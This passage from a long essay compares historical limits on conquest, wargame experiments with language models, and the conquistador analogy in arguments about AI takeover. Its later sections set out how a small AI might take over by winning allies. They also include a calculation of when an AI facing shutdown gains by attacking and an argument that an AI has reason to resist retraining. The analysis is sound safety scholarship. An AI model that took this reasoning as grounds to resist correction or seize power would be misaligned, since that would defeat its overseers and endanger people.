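Hadrian's eastern frontier lasted for about 80 years, with some Roman gains in the 160s. In the 190s Septimius Severus annexed northern Mesopotamia, which he called a bulwark for Syria. Cassius Dio, a senator at the time, attributed the annexation to a desire for glory. He complained in his *Roman History* that the new province yielded very little, cost vast sums and involved Rome in the wars of peoples who lived closer to the Parthians. Rome's involvement in these wars is an example of the turbulent frontier, from some 1,650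 years before Galbraith's examples.

### Ming China leaves Vietnam and the ocean

Hongwu, who founded China's Ming dynasty in 1368, also left his successors written advice. In the final version, from 1395, he named fifteen countries that they must not invade, including Korea, Japan and Vietnam. He reasoned that these lands were too remote to supply a Chinese garrison and that their people would make poor subjects. He warned his descendants not to attack them for the sake of glory. But he thought China had to be ready to fight the peoples of the northern steppe.

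Hongwu's son, the Yongle emperor, invaded Vietnam in 1406, only eight years after his father died, and annexed it the next year. In 1418 a landowner named Lê Lợi began a revolt. In the autumn of 1427 his men ambushed a large Ming relief army in a mountain pass and killed its commander. Wang Tong, the senior Ming general left in the country, then agreed to withdraw without waiting for permission. Yongle's grandson, the Xuande emperor, had Wang imprisoned but accepted the withdrawal.

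Xuande had already told two advisers that he would like to restore a Vietnamese king, and he cited Hongwu's instructions. Other ministers objected that withdrawal would look weak. Xuande was probably sincere, but he had been on the throne since 1425 and followed the instructions only after his army had lost. The Ming could have sent another army, so the withdrawal was partly restraint and partly defeat. Lê Lợi made the withdrawal easier to accept by sending tribute and envoys, which preserved the emperor's claim to be his superior. No later Chinese dynasty annexed Vietnam, although a Qing army briefly occupied Hanoi in the winter of 1788–89.

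Between 1405 and 1433, the admiral Zheng He led seven huge fleets into the Indian Ocean. His soldiers could overpower many of the states they visited. In about 1411 they captured a ruler in Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, and took him to China, where the Yongle emperor released him. The Ming dynasty used the fleets to collect tribute and impress foreign rulers. It never tried to govern the places they reached, so ending the voyages meant giving up influence rather than a plan of conquest.

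Cost is the best explanation for the first halt. Yongle was paying for the fleets, the war in Vietnam, campaigns in Mongolia and a new capital at Beijing. In 1421 he imprisoned his finance minister, Xia Yuanji, who had objected to the expense of another Mongolian campaign. When Yongle's son took the throne in 1424, he released Xia and cancelled the voyages. But Xuande ordered a seventh voyage in 1430, a few months after Xia died, so the government could still find the money when the emperor wanted a voyage.

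Court politics helps to explain why Zheng He's fleet never made an eighth voyage. Zheng He was a eunuch, one of the palace servants whom emperors used to get around the civil service, and many scholar-officials resented the eunuchs' power. In 1435 the Xuande emperor died and left the throne to a seven-year-old, whose senior advisers preferred to save money. According to later accounts, an official named Liu Daxia hid the war ministry's files on Vietnam when a powerful eunuch wanted to invade it again. Liu also appears in a similar story about Zheng He's records. Later writers may have embellished both stories.

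Many historians also cite the northern frontier as a reason the voyages ended. Mongols captured the emperor in 1449, and the Ming later spent enormous sums on walls. These events can explain why nobody revived the voyages, but not why they stopped 16 years before the capture. The capital had moved close to the steppe by 1421, so the court was already paying more attention to the north. The court was still willing to wage war elsewhere, since it sent several large armies to the Burmese border between 1436 and 1449.

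### Spain stops using the word "conquest"

In April 1550 Charles V ordered a halt to new conquests in the Americas until a panel of theologians and officials had decided how Spain could conduct them justly. The panel met at Valladolid that summer and again in 1551. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a scholar of Aristotle, argued that war was lawful because the Indians were naturally inferior, because idolatry and human sacrifice deserved punishment, because Spaniards had a duty to rescue the victims, and because conquest would make preaching easier. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas took five days to read out his reply. He argued that the Indians were rational people with proper governments, that Christians had no authority to punish unbelievers who had never been their subjects, and that a war to save the victims of sacrifice would kill many more people than it saved.

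The judges never published a joint verdict. Still, it is remarkable that a king whose armies were winning stopped to ask whether he had the right to use them. Charles also had a political motive for limiting conquest, because he feared that the conquistadors would become a hereditary nobility beyond his control. After he restricted their encomiendas in 1542, rebels led by Gonzalo Pizarro killed the viceroy of Peru.

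The order had little effect in Chile. Governor Pedro de Valdivia established Concepción in 1550 and kept founding towns in Mapuche country until his death in 1553. By 1556 the Crown was again authorising expeditions from Peru.

In July 1573 Philip II issued ordinances that replaced the word "conquest" with "pacification", so that nobody would take the old word as permission to use force. Unlicensed expeditions were punishable by death. Settlers had to win people over with gifts, trade and preaching. They could still fight those who resisted the settlement, as long as they did no more harm than necessary, and this exception was wide enough to allow most of what had gone on before.

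Juan de Oñate colonised New Mexico under these rules in 1598. After the people of Acoma, a town on top of a high rock, killed about a dozen of his men, his soldiers stormed it and killed hundreds of people. Oñate sentenced many of the survivors to 20 years of servitude and ordered that two dozen men each have a foot cut off. In 1614 a court in Mexico City convicted him of cruelty, among other offences, and banished him from New Mexico. Courts could therefore punish a conqueror, but this conviction came 15 years after the attack, and Spain kept the colony. In Chile, the Crown even legalised the enslavement of Mapuche war captives in 1608.

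Peaceful methods had their best results where war had already failed. The Spaniards had fought the nomadic peoples of northern Mexico, whom they called Chichimecas, for nearly forty years. In the late 1580s the viceroys began withdrawing soldiers and giving out food, clothes and tools instead. In 1591 they sent about 400 Tlaxcalan families to settle among the Chichimecas. The war died down within a few years, and the new policy cost less than fighting. Philip II also held back when he saw a large enough danger. When the governor of the Philippines proposed conquering China with a few thousand men, the king told him in 1577 to drop the idea and seek China's friendship.

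### British sea power and American bombs

After the Napoleonic Wars, no other navy could challenge Britain's, and British forces held most of the French and Dutch colonies. Britain gave many of them back. It returned Java to the Dutch in 1816, five years after capturing it, and Martinique, Guadeloupe and Réunion to France. The foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, wrote in 1814 that Britain's reputation on the Continent mattered more than Dutch colonies. He also wanted a Dutch kingdom strong enough to help contain France. Java had been losing money under British rule, which made it easier to give up.

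What Britain kept supports Castlereagh's explanation. The Cape of Good Hope, Ceylon, Mauritius and Malta were all useful naval bases for protecting its shipping. Britain returned much of the rest to secure a stable Europe. Returning these colonies was restraint in the full sense, because the Dutch and French could not have retaken them by force.

Britain also used its navy against the Atlantic slave trade. It had banned its own subjects from the trade in 1807, but a British judge ruled in 1817 that the navy could not search a French slave ship in peacetime without France's agreement. Ministers therefore negotiated treaties, and paid Spain £400,000 for one. By the 1860s the navy had freed about 150,000 people from captured ships. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the campaign cost Britain nearly 2 per cent of its national income a year for 60 years, including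 losses to its sugar colonies and trade. Costs on that scale are difficult to explain by self-interest alone.

In suppressing the slave trade, Britain was much less patient with weak states than with strong ones. The United States refused to allow searches of its ships until 1862, and Britain did not go to war over it. In 1850 British warships seized slave ships in Brazil's own harbours, and Brazil suppressed the trade soon afterwards. In 1851 the navy bombarded Lagos, in what is now Nigeria, and replaced its king with one who promised to end the trade. Britain annexed the town ten years later, so a moral aim that had at first restrained British power became a reason to extend it.

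The British Empire grew by roughly 10 million square miles and 400 million people between 1815 and 1914. Castlereagh's restraint had applied to the colonies of European states whose cooperation Britain wanted. British ministers had no comparable need for the cooperation of rulers in the Punjab or Burma.

The American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, is weaker evidence of restraint than it first appears, because it probably fell short of a decisive advantage over the Soviet Union. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and some 50 in mid-1948, and each took a team of specialists about two days to assemble. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that the planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself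 make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning much of Western Europe. To win, the United States would then have had to occupy the largest country in the world with an army that had shrunk from about eight million people to well under one million. Soldiers overseas had demonstrated in 1946 to be sent home, and only a minority of Americans supported a preventive war. Some officials also thought a surprise attack would be immoral.

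### Which limits lasted

| Limit | Main reasons | Could the ruler probably have gone further? | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome in Germany, AD 16 | Danger, cost, perhaps rivalry with Germanicus | Doubtful | For most of Germany, permanently |
| Rome in Britain, under Augustus and Tiberius | Cost | Yes | Until AD 43 |
| Hadrian in the east, 117 | Danger, revolts | Not easily | About 80 years |
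| Ming in Vietnam, 1427 | Defeat, cost, Hongwu's instructions | Perhaps | Rest of the dynasty |
| Ming voyages, 1433 | Cost, court politics, later the northern frontier | Yes | Rest of the dynasty |
| Spanish suspension, 1550 | Principle, control of the conquistadors | Yes | About six years, and not in Chile |
| Spanish ordinances, 1573 | Principle, control, cost | Yes | The wording lasted, but the wars went on |
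| British return of Java, 1816 | European alliances, cost | Yes | Permanently |

The reasons overlap, and eight cases chosen because they are well known cannot show how often each kind works. Still, the limits that lasted longest were those that later rulers had their own reasons to keep. Later Roman emperors faced the same forests and much the same enemies across the Rhine. Later British governments still wanted good relations with the Dutch. The Ming voyages ended for good partly because the money, ships and officials needed to resume them were put to other uses.

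Low expected profits kept Rome from conquering Britain, but only until an emperor needed a victory. Roman politics rewarded conquest so heavily that restraint was risky, as Hadrian found. In Ming China, many of the most influential officials benefited from ending foreign ventures, because those ventures strengthened their rivals at court. Domestic politics can therefore support or undo a limit on expansion, depending on who expects to benefit from the next campaign.

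Limits based on principle were least effective where the people who had to obey them stood to gain from breaking them. Valdivia and Oñate were far from any court, as Wellesley was when he got around Pitt's India Act. Las Casas had the king's attention but no one in Chile to enforce his views. The British campaign against the slave trade lasted longer because it had ships, treaties, judges and wide public support.

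Even a ruler who sincerely sets a limit can seldom bind a successor to it. If each new ruler has a one in five chance of abandoning the limit, it has about a 33 per cent chance of surviving five successions. Hongwu wrote down his advice for his family and told them never to change it, but his son ignored it within a decade of Hongwu's death.

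## Experiments that give people or language models an advantage

Experimenters decide who will be strong before play begins, so they don't have to infer the advantage from the victory, as historians often do with Pizarro. If they assign strength at random, it is also unrelated to wealth, distance or earlier wars. But these experiments leave out most of what made conquest difficult. Human players risk only a few euros, language models risk nothing, and neither has subjects, officers or successors to manage.

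### People with unequal strength

*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested Hirshleifer's paradox of power in 24 experiments with 279 people. The participants divided their resources between production and fighting, as in Hirshleifer's model.

The results supported the paradox. In a later summary, Hirshleifer and his co-authors add that the richer side gains ground only when conflict is decisive enough. Most players behaved much as self-interest predicts, although they would have earned more in total by fighting less. They cooperated somewhat more when they kept the same partner than when partners changed, and more in the sixteenth round than on average. Repeated dealings may therefore encourage some restraint between neighbours, but the effect was modest.

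Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, let people bargain before they fought. At a laboratory in Munich, 288 people played 30 rounds in changing pairs, for a prize of 549 points, or about 11 euros. If bargaining failed, both players bought units of effort, and each player's chance of winning the whole prize equaled their share of the total effort. In nearly equal pairs, a unit cost the stronger player 4 points and the weaker player 5. In very unequal pairs, it cost them 2 and 7 points. The computer chose the stronger player at random in each round.

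In half the sessions, the computer proposed dividing the prize in proportion to the players' strength, and the players normally fought if either refused. In the other half, each player demanded a share, and they fought if the demands added up to more than the prize.

| How often pairs fought | Nearly equal strength | Very unequal strength |
|---|---|---|
| Computer proposed a division | 34% | 36% |
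| Players made their own demands | 27% | 53% |

A large advantage hardly changed the rate of conflict when the computer proposed terms that matched the players' strength, which fits Fearon's argument, but it doubled the rate when players had to find the terms themselves. One reason may be that nearly equal players had an obvious solution in an even split. Of their demands, 67 per cent were for half the prize, compared with 13 per cent in very unequal pairs. But giving very unequal pairs a suggested division, which they were free to ignore, lowered their rate of conflict only from 53 to 51 per cent, so a shortage of obvious solutions cannot be the whole explanation. Many players asked for more than their proportional share, including 89 per cent of the weaker ones.

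The computer's proposal also shows whether a strong player will accept something like tribute instead of fighting. In very unequal pairs, it offered the stronger player 427 points and the weaker one 122. Fighting would in theory earn them an average of 332 and 27 points, 95 fewer each. Stronger players refused the proposal 8.6 per cent of the time and weaker players 32.9 per cent. Herbst and colleagues suggest that some weaker players disliked the certainty of ending up behind, and fought for a small chance of coming out ahead.

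Whether the stronger players accepted an offer depended on its size. When the computer offered them only 305 points, less than they could expect from a fight, they refused 45 per cent of the time. Moctezuma's offer of yearly tribute likewise gave Cortés's soldiers less than they could expect from fighting.

In experiments that Herbst and colleagues summarise, Kimbrough and Sheremeta let one player offer the other a payment to avoid a fight. Players used these payments, and larger ones made conflict less likely. But in a small-scale example of the commitment problem, some recipients took the money and fought anyway, and the players who had paid them retaliated.

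### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also given such choices to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, an early study, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as leaders of simulated nations. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. Those models are now several generations old.

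In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led one of two nuclear powers. One power had 1,944 warheads, while the other had 347 and a larger army. On every turn, both models announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind intended for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

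| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | Never |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | Twice, by accident |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | Once, by choice |

The wins don't include games that a model played against itself. The experiment created the accidents by sometimes replacing a model's action with a more extreme one.

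Whether the stronger side pressed its advantage depended more on which model played it and whether the game had a deadline than on its strength. GPT-5.2 had the larger nuclear force in the games without a deadline, but it held back and lost all of them. With a deadline, it escalated sharply and usually won. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then ordered a broad nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. Payne concludes that superior weapons bring no benefit if opponents believe their owner will not use them. Using or threatening to use nuclear weapons did not reliably work either. Opponents reduced their level of force after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions.

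The rules of the game explain much of this. On each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, so a restrained player lost ground however many warheads it had. The winner did not have to garrison the territory, pay to govern it or face revolts, so Strabo's reasons for leaving Britain alone would not have applied. Payne's results can show how far a model will go to win, but not whether it would stop once further gains were no longer worthwhile.

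Rules also mattered in *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), where 15 models played 54 matches in which each side tried to destroy the other's base. Under the later version of the rules, models rushed for nuclear weapons in 78 per cent of matches, and typically only one side launched. Ricci attributes this one-sidedness largely to the rules, which made launches secret and simultaneous, rather than to a failure of deterrence.

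### How much comes from the script

Language models are trained on a lot of history and fiction about wars, and may play the part that a prompt suggests. Payne described the leader of one state as unpredictable and "intuitive with bravado". When Gemini played that leader, it repeated the phrase and described the style as a tool it used on purpose. Payne also named one side in each game as the aggressor, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Claude cited both the role and the warning as reasons to attack. This reasoning resembles Fearon's account of a declining power, but much of it came from the prompt.

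Payne replies that every model played both sides, and that the three behaved very differently when given the same descriptions. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it does not show how aggressive any of them would have been with a different script. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from the effect of the rest of the story.

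Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of prompts more directly in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about crises between states, and varied the country that a model was advising. Eight models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, but recommended an attack in under 2 per cent.

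These rates look much lower than Payne's, partly because a game contains many decisions. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, it would use them at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games. That is still far below the 64 to 86 per cent in Payne's games, which averaged about 16 turns. Opponents that also escalated and rules that gave territory to the more aggressive side probably explain part of the gap.

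The models recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. They may have recommended them less often to the United States because it has many other means of force. They may also have been repeating descriptions of each country from their training data. In a smaller set of answers that Jensen and colleagues examined closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Because the study changed a country's reputation along with its strength, its results cannot separate the effects of the two.

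Models often changed their advice when asked the same question again. All five of a model's answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Payne ran only six games between each pair of models, so chance may explain some of the differences between them.

### A strong ally and a weak one

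*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) came closer to testing restraint. Its game is based on American efforts to acquire Greenland from Denmark, so the strongest member of an alliance wants territory that belongs to a much weaker one. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada for five rounds. They could make offers, appeal to institutions, concede, or apply military or economic pressure.

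Escalation, which included harsh public statements and threats to leave the alliance, made up 10.7 per cent of actions with the basic prompt. It rose to 28.6 per cent when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility, although no one's strength had changed. It was 10.9 per cent when the prompt stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future. The United States obtained a concession without coercion in only 1.9 per cent of the games with clean data.

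These rates combine all six roles, so they count a Danish response to American pressure as escalation too and do not show how often the United States pressed its advantage. The data also have a serious flaw, because Adl and Williams classify 317 of their 2,572 English-language games as the output of a stand-in program instead of real language models. The effect of the legal wording still suggests that a stated principle can change what a model does. But the models gave up nothing by respecting the law, whereas Valdivia and Oñate would have had to give up land and labour to respect the Spanish limits on conquest they were supposed to follow.

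None of these studies can show what a model would do if it believed the stakes were real. The same doubt applies to students in Munich playing for 11 euros, although they did keep some of their winnings.

### What nobody has varied

Some experiments bear on the fear of other powers. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), language models repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. Adding a third player raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points. Telling the players when the game would end also raised it, which gives some independent support to Payne's finding about deadlines. The third player was a separate power, so the experiment doesn't show how factions inside a society under attack would affect the outcome.

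None of these experiments varied whether local allies were available. A player could not recruit an opposing state's local enemies, as Cortés recruited the Tlaxcalans against the Aztecs, or buy off its bankers and generals. The experiments also did not vary how divided the weaker side was, or let an epidemic strike one side harder than the other. The leaders had no domestic rivals to impress with a victory, and no successors who might abandon a limit they had set.

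Payne's accidents somewhat resemble an officer's disobedience, because a state could end up doing more than its leader had ordered. But the leader never had to decide whether to keep or return the territory, as the Russian government had to with Tashkent and Ili.

The most important thing the existing games leave out is the cost of governing conquered territory. An experimenter could charge the winner a fee for each territory it holds each round, raise the fee with each new territory, and let the loser offer tribute instead of being conquered. Players who expanded further than Gilpin's rule predicts would show a taste for conquest, which the existing games cannot distinguish from a wish to win.

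## The conquistador analogy in arguments about AI takeover

Writers who warn that AI could take over the world often point to the Spanish conquests. Kokotajlo used them in 2020 to answer people who thought an AI starting out in one laboratory would need almost god-like technology to take over, because it would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

### The argument

Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly as follows:

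1. Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque each took over a large region within a few years.
2. Each had a tiny fraction of the region's resources, technology and cunning that were better than his opponents' but not vastly better, little knowledge of the place at the start, and quarrels on his own side.
3. An AI could have advantages at least as large as theirs.
4. So a small AI might take over the world in mildly favourable circumstances, without being stronger than everyone else combined.

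For the third premise, Kokotajlo suggests that better software might be enough, such as software for flying military drones, breaking into computers, analysing intelligence or writing propaganda. He calls the history suggestive but says it proves nothing about AI.

In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described conquest as a diplomatic process in which a conqueror beats rivals one at a time. Each victory brings allies for the next because others come to expect that they will end up obeying him. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés landed with about 500 men and had at least 80,000 for the final assault on Tenochtitlan, a little over seven doublings. But one bad defeat can end the process. If each of seven doublings had an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing them all would be 21 per cent.

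The three cases fit the premises unevenly.

| | Cortés | Pizarro | Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few resources | At first, but new arrivals more than doubled his Spanish force in 1520 | Yes | Yes, but with more support from home |
| Modest edge | Disputed | Disputed | Yes on land, larger at sea |
| Little knowledge of the region | Yes | Less so | Less so |
| Quarrels on his own side | Yes | Yes | Yes |
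| Took over a large region | Yes, with a huge native army | Yes, but the last Inca state lasted until 1572 | No, only ports |

Albuquerque had the smallest advantage on land and conquered the least territory. In America, the Spaniards' survival at Cuzco suggests that steel and horses gave them more than a modest advantage. Kokotajlo points out that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for native cloth armour, so the metal armour, at least, cannot have been far superior. Still, the larger the Spanish advantage was, the less we can learn from these conquests about an AI only somewhat better than its opponents.

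Kokotajlo supports his guess about cunning with a thought experiment in which Cortés trains 500 local warriors to use his equipment and then leaves. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, and he is probably right, but they would have lacked more than cunning. They would have had no ships bringing them men and gunpowder, and they could not have claimed to represent a distant empire. Kokotajlo accepts that this claim may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro a hearing.

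### Disease, failures, allies and ports

Matthew Barnett, who now works at the AI company Mechanize, objected that disease had destroyed the American empires and that technology and strategy had mattered much less. Kokotajlo replied that no plague helped Albuquerque, and that disease only added to the conquerors' other advantages. He argued that even if disease cut an empire's strength by 90 per cent, the Spaniards still beat an opponent 1,000 times their size instead of 10,000. Barnett thought an empire that had lost nine tenths of its people would hardly function, so its strength would fall by far more than nine tenths.

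The evidence from Mexico favours Kokotajlo. The epidemic of 1520 probably killed at most half the population, and it struck Cortés's allies too. The Mexica still defended their capital for more than two months the next year. Peru is less clear, because smallpox may have started the Inca civil war by killing Huayna Capac. Albuquerque is a weak counterexample to the disease explanation, since he conquered no empire. The East India Company is a better one, because it took Bengal without an epidemic that weakened only its opponents.

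A second objection is that Kokotajlo picked successful cases. When someone at the talk asked about failed conquistadors, he guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died "of starvation or something". If only Cortés and Pizarro count as successes, the success rate would be between 14 and 25 per cent. That rate is high enough to worry about, and it fits his claim that small forces "occasionally" win.

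But local people fought the Spaniards off in Florida and southern Chile, so starvation is a poor description of what happened there. Kokotajlo's other reply, that the Americas had no more empires of that size to attack, suggests that success depended on the target as well as the attacker. We cannot tell from his cases whether an AI would find modern society more like the Inca empire or Florida.

He accepts that local allies were crucial and builds them into his prediction. People with AI advisers might defeat people without them, and the advisers might then turn out to be the real rulers. This is a good answer to the objection that relying on allies rules out a takeover. The allies' role also changes what the precedent shows, because Cortés joined a war that Tlaxcala was already fighting and ended up in charge, rather than defeating an empire with 500 men. An AI in his position would need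 human groups that feared one another more than they feared it. They would also have to misjudge how strong it was about to become, as the Tlaxcalans misjudged how many Spaniards would follow.

More recently, Kokotajlo has considered a later stage at which allies are unnecessary. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, a 2025 interview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he says that whoever controls all the AIs in the future "does not need humans". Conquistadors always needed other people, so the Spanish cases are relevant only to the period when an AI still depends on people.

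Kokotajlo responded to the objection that seizing ports is not ruling a region by arguing that Albuquerque still won many battles against larger forces, and that Malacca was a populous city-state. This is a fair answer about fighting, but it doesn't show that the Portuguese could rule a region, since they lost most of their advantage a short march from their ships. Albuquerque's success is better evidence that a small power can control other people's trade than that it can govern them.

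### Would a stronger AI prefer to trade?

Even an AI that could win a war might do better by making a deal. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue this in *AI Rights for Human Safety* for AIs of roughly human ability whose goals differ from ours and that could win or lose a conflict with us.

Under present law, such an AI is the property of a company. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent, the company will want to shut it down or retrain it. The AI can foresee this and has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to act quickly. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to conflict.

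Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to destroy the other side would be useless, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a breach. But courts could enforce many small bargains, such as trading computing power for a cure for a cancer. As the gains from trade accumulated, both sides would have more to lose from war. Peace would then be stable as long as each side expected the other to keep it, though both might still attack if they lost that trust.

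They also use the argument, familiar from Fearon, that war destroys resources the two sides could share. In their example, war destroys 20 per cent of all resources and each side is equally likely to win, so both gain from any division that gives each more than 40 per cent.

When one side is far stronger, the same arithmetic shows that a bargain could be rational for both sides and still be a disaster for the weaker one. If an AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy 1 per cent of resources, it could expect to get about 98 per cent by fighting, so it would have no reason to leave humanity more than about 2 per cent. If the resource were land, that would be too little to house everyone even at the population density of Bangladesh, which would take about 4 per cent of the world's total, not counting land for growing food.

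Barnett has also argued that an AI would probably prefer compromise, because it could get rich lawfully and because a takeover plot becomes more likely to leak as more allies join. This is a problem for Kokotajlo's account, in which a small force grows by recruiting allies. But plots sometimes succeed even when their targets have grounds for suspicion. Siraj-ud-Daulah had reason to distrust Mir Jafar before Plassey and still left him in command of the cavalry.

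Any such bargain depends on the weaker side having something to offer. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. For example, an AI that wants to find prime numbers might be able to find 1,000 of them or repair ten server racks in an hour, while a person can repair one rack. The AI could find 100 primes in the time it takes to repair a rack, so it gains by giving a person anything it values at less than 100 primes to do the repair. But if the energy that keeps the person alive for that hour could have found 200 primes, the AI would do better without the person. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade could fail for this reason, and that legal rights would not restrain an AI strong enough to win with almost no losses.

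*AGI and War* responds to the economist Garett Jones, who suggested that powerful AIs would trade with us because powerful people today trade with the powerless. Most of the value of production now goes to people, so killing them would destroy most of what a conqueror might want. Advanced AI could end that protection by making human labour unnecessary.

Native labour was the most valuable thing in Mexico and Peru, and the Spanish conquerors took it by force through encomiendas instead of buying it. Their usefulness gave the native people some protection from extermination but not from conquest.

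The stronger side must also be able to keep its word. *Will AI and humanity go to war*, which applies the bargaining theory of war to AI, argues that commitment problems are especially likely between AIs and humans. It argues that mistakes about relative strength are also especially likely, because AI systems are hard to measure and interpret. Salib and Goldstein recognise that an AI might use its earnings to become strong enough to stop cooperating. They would forbid it to buy weapons or to improve itself without human oversight, and they note that fines could deter an AI that owned property. Pitt's India Act placed a similar limit on the East India Company in 1784, but Wellesley found ways around it within 15 years.

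An AI's incentive to attack also depends on what it can expect if it doesn't. Suppose that a successful takeover is worth 100 to it and a failed one nothing. If its owner is about to shut it down and peace is worth only 5, it should attack if its chance of success is above 5 per cent. If peaceful trade is worth 60, it should hold back unless that chance is above 60 per cent. Cortés was roughly in the first situation, since he faced arrest if he went home empty-handed.

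*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that classic accounts of the danger assume an AI that could take over very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, the AI's choice about whether to attempt a takeover becomes much more complicated. Kokotajlo's cases do not support the assumption, since Cortés nearly lost everything in 1520.

### The East India Company and other precedents

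In January 2026, *Precedents for the Unprecedented* matched historical examples to thirteen ways that superintelligent AI could go wrong. Its examples of takeover include Cortés, Pizarro, the Portuguese, the Normans and the East India Company, as well as Sam Altman's return to OpenAI five days after its board dismissed him. The essay is useful as a catalogue, but it does not count failed takeovers. It also lists Napoleon and Julius Caesar as precedents for an unstoppable AI, although a coalition defeated Napoleon and senators murdered Caesar.

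The essay presents the Company as an organisation that began with narrow commercial goals and drifted into government. On this view, an AI introduced to manage trade or logistics might gain control of a society without a sudden coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises the related worry that, even without a takeover, people may lose influence over governments and the economy as AI replaces human labour and thought. The Company is an imperfect model for this gradual loss of influence because its power in Bengal also came from plots and battles.

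The historian William Dalrymple drew a more hopeful lesson in a *New York Times* essay of August 2026, which Common Dreams' *Break Up Big Tech* reports. He compared today's technology companies with the East India Company, which had an army of more than 200,000 at its peak and counted about 40 per cent of members of Parliament among its shareholders. Britain still nationalised the company's Indian possessions in 1858, after the rebellion of 1857. Dalrymple concluded that "states can master corporations" but that today's governments lack the nerve.

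Both lessons have some support, because Parliament did regain control, but only 101 years after Plassey. The Company also depended on Britain for its charter and senior officials, which gave ministers a hold over it that they might not have over an AI. Nationalisation moved the people of India from the Company's rule to the Crown's without freeing them. A government could likewise regain control of an AI company without returning power to anyone else who had lost it.

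*al-Mamluk Takeover* describes a precedent from inside a state. In 1250 slave soldiers in Egypt, whom their masters had trained to be loyal, killed the sultan and took power, and their successors ruled until 1517. Like these soldiers, and unlike the conquistadors, an AI would start out under its owners' control. People can also switch off a data centre if they realise in time that they need to, whereas the Mexica could not attack Spain.

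### What a precedent can prove

Cortés showed that a small force can take over a much larger society, though he needed allies to do it. It is therefore unsafe to dismiss an AI takeover simply because the AI would start small. But Cortés did not have to defeat China and the Ottoman Empire as well, and nobody has ever conquered the world, so his success does not show that the same process would work on a global scale.

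Examples are much less useful for estimating how likely something is. Suppose ten similar expeditions set out. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 1 per cent. If each had a 1 in 5 chance, it would be about 89 per cent, and with a 1 in 2 chance, 99.9 per cent. Learning that at least one succeeded makes 1 in 1,000 very hard to believe, but barely helps us choose between 1 in 5 and 1 in 2.

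Choosing between them would require a full count of attempts, and explaining why some succeeded would require a comparison group. A commenter made the second point about *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, which uses child rulers and their advisers as a precedent for AI. If advisers overthrew adult emperors as often as child monarchs, the gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser may not have made overthrow more likely. Similarly, the conquistadors' successes can show how much a modest edge matters only if we know how comparable expeditions did without one.

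## What today's AI systems and companies show about each factor

Nobody has yet used AI to conquer a country, so the evidence from 2025 and 2026 can only show whether the conditions that favoured past conquests exist now. This evidence is relevant to two dangers. An AI system might seize power for its own aims, as in Kokotajlo's argument from the conquistadors, or a few people might seize power with the help of AI systems that obey them. Some facts make one danger smaller and the other larger.

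### Allies and power stations

Cortés needed the Tlaxcalans, and Clive was unwilling to attack at Plassey without Mir Jafar. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that advanced AI could free a small group from depending on other people's cooperation. Seizing a modern state requires soldiers to hold the streets and officials to run the ministries, and a coup can fail because too many of them refuse. If a few people controlled AI systems that did this work, no soldiers or officials could stop a coup by refusing. The three researchers also worried that a developer might build secret loyalties into systems that an army or government later adopts.

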